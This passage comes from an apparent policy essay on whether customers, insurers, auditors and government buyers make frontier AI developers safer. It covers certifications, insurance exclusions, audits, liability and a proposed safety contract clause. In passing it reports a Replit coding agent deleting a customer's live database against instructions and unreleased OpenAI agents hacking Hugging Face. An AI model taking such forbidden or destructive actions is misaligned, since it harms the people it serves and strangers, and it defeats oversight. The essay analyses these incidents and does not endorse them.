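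E(X) is the buyer's own return. If model A is also more useful to hackers who attack other people, neither number changes.

### What customers check before they sign

The table lists the main requirements. Each lets someone refuse a supplier, but most concern the buyer's own data or use of the model.

| Requirement | Subject of the check | Who checks | If the supplier or model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
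| Security questionnaire | Data storage, staff access, breach reporting | The customer's security office | No contract, or repairs by an agreed date |
| SOC 2 report | Controls that protect customers' data | An accounting firm the supplier pays | The report lists the failures, and customers decide what to do |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Processes for managing AI | A certification body the supplier pays | No certificate, or suspension of an existing one |
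| Bank rules on model risk | Whether a model suits the bank's purpose | Independent staff at the bank, and then its supervisors | The bank limits or stops its use |
| Insurance | Likely size and number of claims | The insurer | A higher price, an exclusion or no cover |
| Public purchasing rules | Terms the government sets | The agency that buys | No purchase, or an end to use |
| Frontier audit | The developer's safety and security, including internal use | Independent experts with confidential access | A critical report, with further effects only if a contract or law provides them |

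A security questionnaire takes the customer little effort, but it relies on the supplier's own answers. A SOC 2 report is better evidence, because an outside accounting firm tests the supplier's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers how well they worked over a period of months. The insurer could learn from a Type 2 report whether former employees kept their access to policyholders' records, but not whether the model helps people write malicious software.

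ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how a company manages AI. A certified company needs an AI policy, named people in charge, and procedures for assessing risks and correcting mistakes. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks. The standard sets no minimum period for testing a model. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025 and dropped its commitment to pause thirteen months later. The standard did not require such a commitment.

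Banks have long tested models, beginning with statistical formulas for credit and trading. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, US supervisors told banks to have people who hadn't built a model challenge it, to compare its predictions with outcomes, and to do the same for models they bought. They also told banks to plan for a supplier withdrawing a model. A bank that follows this guidance for a frontier model has to retest each important use when the version changes. This slows the bank's adoption, but the developer can still release the model to everyone else.

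### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain legal claims. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities to maintain sales. The best-known ones cover copyright. In September 2023, for example, Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued over text or code from its Copilot products, provided they had used the built-in filters.

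This promise gives both sides a reason to take care, because Microsoft pays if its filters fail and the customer loses its protection if it turns the filters off. A similar indemnity for cyberattacks would be much harder to write. A copyright owner can sue the company that published the text, but the victim of a hacker usually has no claim against an unrelated company that uses the same model.

### Insurers withdraw some cover and sell it back

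Many companies have long had AI cover without knowing it, because ordinary liability policies didn't mention AI. US insurers are now removing that cover. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO, unrelated to the ISO/IEC standard), which drafts standard policy wording, published forms that exclude harm from generative AI. The broadest form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. By April 2026, five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to use the forms or their own equivalents (Rosanes 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

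By 31 July, insurers had made 4,078 state-level filings, of which 2,369 were in force, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). The count comes from Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance. Each filing lets an insurer use the wording in one state, so the count doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) expected that number to stay unclear until policies came up for renewal.

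The broadest form of exclusion applies to any claim that arises from generative AI. If a builder uses AI only for one cost estimate, the insurer may refuse a later claim to which that estimate contributed. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

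An insurer that applies a blanket exclusion treats careful and careless customers alike. Those customers must pay for their own losses, which gives them a reason to choose a safer model. But to influence the developer, an insurer has to charge less to cover safer models or insist on particular safeguards. Property insurers have done this with buildings. Tomei and colleagues describe owners who replaced roofs and made other repairs to get better terms as premiums rose.

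Insurers have begun to sell explicit AI cover:

- In September 2026 the British insurer CFC added it to its intellectual property policy, following a similar move by Beazley, according to McGee (2026), in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*.
- In November Cowbell launched a separate policy for small firms that use AI agents, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*.

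Snape (2026) writes in *Does AI need its own insurance market?* that much of the risk from AI still falls under older types of insurance, such as cyber and professional liability.

The closest link between insurance and testing is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The company has argued that insurers can require safety steps before a product is certified (Fortune, 2025). According to LRQA, which offers services based on the standard, an audit covers a supplier's policies, controls and technical safeguards, and includes thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. LRQA names the software companies UiPath and Intercom and the voice AI company ElevenLabs as early adopters, none of which builds frontier models.

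In October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' body that developed SOC 2, launched a joint certification. They call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). If it becomes as routine as SOC 2, many more buyers will ask how an agent behaves as well as how it stores data.

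AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. A lenient test would bring in more customers. Its founders reply that AIUC would bear the losses if certified agents failed. This is a stronger safeguard than Anderson found in software certification in the 1990s, when laboratories lost nothing if a product they had certified proved insecure. But it works only for losses the policy covers.

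### Governments as customers

A government can obtain contract terms that few companies could. Tomei and colleagues cite the US military, whose suppliers must meet detailed rules on cybersecurity, performance and reporting. They acknowledge that such rules are expensive to follow, which can keep smaller suppliers out.

In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to stop using systems that didn't meet minimum requirements. High-impact uses include decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. These rules go further than most corporate contracts because they protect people who never chose the product, such as someone applying for benefits. But they apply only to an agency's use of a model, so the developer can sell the same model elsewhere without the tests.

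Governments can also use this buying power against safeguards, as the Pentagon did when it demanded "any lawful use" of Claude. Public purchasing therefore makes AI safer only when the officials who write the terms want it to.

### Audits of frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits that cover much more than a normal customer review. Auditors would look at misuse by criminals, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would examine the whole company, including how it uses models it hasn't released. Such an audit could have covered the unreleased OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, whereas a SOC 2 report on customer data would have been largely irrelevant to them.

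The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them and mainly assess particular systems. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the developer's word and assess risks across the company. The two highest levels are meant to detect deliberate deception by the developer, but nobody yet has the methods to reach them. The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced.

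An audit can go out of date within days if the developer changes the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends a new review after each major release or serious incident, with automatic monitoring in between. It also calls for standard terms so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Finally, it recommends a public body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

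Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI and could gain from more audits. But the paper doesn't oversell what customers can do. It notes that some developers don't sell to companies, that others may see an advantage in cutting corners, and that government requirements may be necessary. Under the voluntary White House Accord, a developer that fails its outside audit would mainly risk its reputation.

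### What customers have changed

Anthropic, the developer most dependent on corporate customers, makes the rival claim in its prospectus, telling investors that these customers have "heightened expectations" of safety and that a lapse could cost it revenue. Like the prospectus's other warnings, this one doesn't show that customers' expectations have changed any model. It also concerns losses to the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the document has little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus that covers them.

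Customers' complaints have changed software. In early 2020, after Zoom's video calls spread through offices and schools, researchers found weak encryption and other flaws, and some organisations banned the product. Zoom stopped adding features for 90 days to work on security. Tomei and colleagues describe how the company hired two security firms to inspect its systems and then introduced end-to-end encryption. They present this as a success for auditing, though the audits were part of Zoom's response to public criticism.

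An AI product changed even faster in July 2025. A coding agent from Replit, whose customers build software by instructing AI, deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to make no changes. He described the incident publicly, and within days Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones, so that an agent working on one couldn't damage the other. Replit made this change to the software around the model, so the model's developer didn't have to do anything.

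The clearest case involving a frontier developer is Anthropic's decision to let customers hold their own monitoring data, which customers wanted for privacy. There is no well-documented case of a corporate customer getting a developer to postpone a frontier model's release for more safety testing. Such cases may exist, since contracts are usually confidential, but so many people work on a major model that a postponed launch would be hard to hide.

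### Three kinds of harm

We can test the rival claim by asking who loses money when an agent deletes a company's data, when a chatbot gives a client wrong advice, and when a model helps a stranger attack someone else.

As the buyer, the insurer has both a strong incentive and the means to guard against an agent deleting its files. It would notice the loss at once and have to pay for the repair. It can refuse to give the agent access until the supplier adds backups and an approval step, and it can test these protections on a copy of its data.

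A chatbot's wrong advice hurts the customer first. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. He took the airline to a tribunal, which in 2024 ordered it to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars. Most people wouldn't go that far over such a sum, so a company with a bad chatbot may pay for only a fraction of its mistakes. Insurance now covers some of these mistakes. ElevenLabs lists wrong information given to a customer as an example of a risk that certified companies can insure.

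In the third situation, a hacker with his own account uses the model to break into a hospital. The insurer uses the same model but has no dealings with the hacker or the hospital. Its summaries are as good as before, and it may never hear of the attack. The insurer would lose something if it became a victim too, or if the government then withdrew the model, as happened with Fable 5.

Suppose in each situation a better safeguard would prevent $100,000 of expected harm a year and cost the insurer $40,000 in higher prices. The insurer's share of the harm is an assumption.

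| Harm | Loss to the insurer | Loss to others | Does the insurer pay $40,000 for the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes its data | $90,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| A chatbot misleads its clients | $50,000 | $50,000 | Yes, but not if the price rises above $50,000 |
| A model helps a stranger attack a hospital | $2,000 | $98,000 | No |

The safeguard is worth the same to society in all three rows, but the buyer's willingness to pay for it falls from $90,000 to $2,000 because less and less of the harm is covered by the buyer's contracts or affects its own finances. Tsoy's model of buyers who pay to reduce mistakes applies to the first two rows but not the third.

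Customers' demands could reduce harm to third parties as a side effect. A model that follows instructions more reliably is less likely to delete a customer's files by mistake, and perhaps less likely to attack other systems on its own. But safeguards meant to stop determined hackers from misusing a model often inconvenience honest customers, for example by blocking a security team's legitimate request, so buyers would prefer weaker ones.

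### Bringing outside harm back to the developer

Supporters of market pressure have four replies. The strongest is that liability gives a developer a reason to protect strangers, because it would have to compensate them for harm. BP spent $65 billion on clean-up and legal settlements after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, according to Tomei and colleagues, and the law made it pay much of that to people who had never bought anything from BP.

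Liability works less well when nobody can trace the harm or when the damage exceeds what the developer owns. Askell and colleagues warn that a company may give too little weight to disasters beyond its ability to pay. For example, a developer worth $100 billion might face a 1 per cent chance of causing $400 billion of damage. The expected damage is $4 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $1 billion because it can lose at most $100 billion. It would refuse to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, although the safeguard would save the public an expected $4 billion. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, a court would also have to divide the blame between the developer and the criminal.

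Insurers have another reason to care, because thousands of their customers may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million to an AI failure in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year on average. If the failures are independent, it will pay more than $20 million less than once in 500 years. If they all come from one fault in one model, it has a 1 per cent chance each year of paying $1 billion and will otherwise pay nothing.

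An insurer in that position has good reason to ask about the underlying model, and more power than any single policyholder to get an answer. But it can also protect itself by excluding AI from its coverage, as many US insurers are preparing to do. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that shared models make the total risk hard to estimate. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects insurance to help mostly with everyday risks from using AI, and less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing it. An insurer also pays only what its policyholder owes, so it pays nothing for an attack if no policyholder is liable.

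The third reply is that a disaster might damage a developer's reputation and lose it customers who weren't harmed. Recent evidence is discouraging, because companies still moved quickly to GPT-6 Astra soon after the Hugging Face incident, although OpenAI's pause and extra tests may have reassured them.

Finally, buyers could agree on common standards. An audit that costs $5 million is too expensive for the insurer, which spends $252,000 a year on its model, but split among 1,000 customers it would cost each of them $5,000. A shared standard would also save the developer from answering 1,000 different questionnaires. Each company would still like the others to pay, so a trade association or a large insurer would probably have to organise it. Sharing the expense doesn't make buyers care more about harm to strangers, so the standard would cover misuse only if someone in the group, such as a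 government agency or a bank that fears attacks by criminals, insisted on it.

### A clause aimed at the safety margin

Most current requirements would be satisfied by a developer that protects customers' data well and gives outside testers three days. A contract clause meant to increase the safety margin would need more specific terms:

1. **Trigger.** The clause applies to every new model and to any update that makes the last evaluation out of date.
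2. **Time.** Outside evaluators get at least 20 working days with the final model and its safeguards, in line with the European Union's code of practice.
3. **Scope.** They test for misuse against third parties and loss of control, as well as errors and leaks.
4. **Independence.** They choose their own tests and publish a summary without the developer's approval.
5. **Consequence.** The customer doesn't adopt the model until it has the results. If a serious problem remains, it can keep the older model at the same price and is released from any minimum spend on the new one.
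6. **Internal use.** The developer reports serious incidents involving unreleased models to the evaluators.

A customer should put the same safety clause into its contracts with every developer. Otherwise it could punish a careful developer by moving its work to a rival whose model nobody had tested.

The clause controls when the customer adopts a model, so the developer can still sell it to others immediately. But the clause can reduce what the developer earns by releasing early. Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion a month, and customers with the clause account for 60 per cent of that. If the developer skips outside testing before launch, those customers wait about a month while the evaluators work, so releasing a month early brings in $400 million instead of $1 billion. If they accounted for only 5 per cent, the early release would still bring in $950 million, and the developer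 would have little reason to wait.

The clause also has a downside for the customers who wait. The insurer can now test a new version from an approved developer in three days, but under this clause it would wait 28 days. It would be more willing to accept the delay if its competitors also had to wait, or if it were content with the older model, as many slow adopters are. A customer whose programmers want the best coding model on launch day would probably refuse.

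A small customer can't obtain such terms alone, but Anthropic's five largest customers, which provide about a quarter of its revenue, could ask for all six. They would have to decide whether protecting people outside their own companies is worth waiting a month for the newest model.
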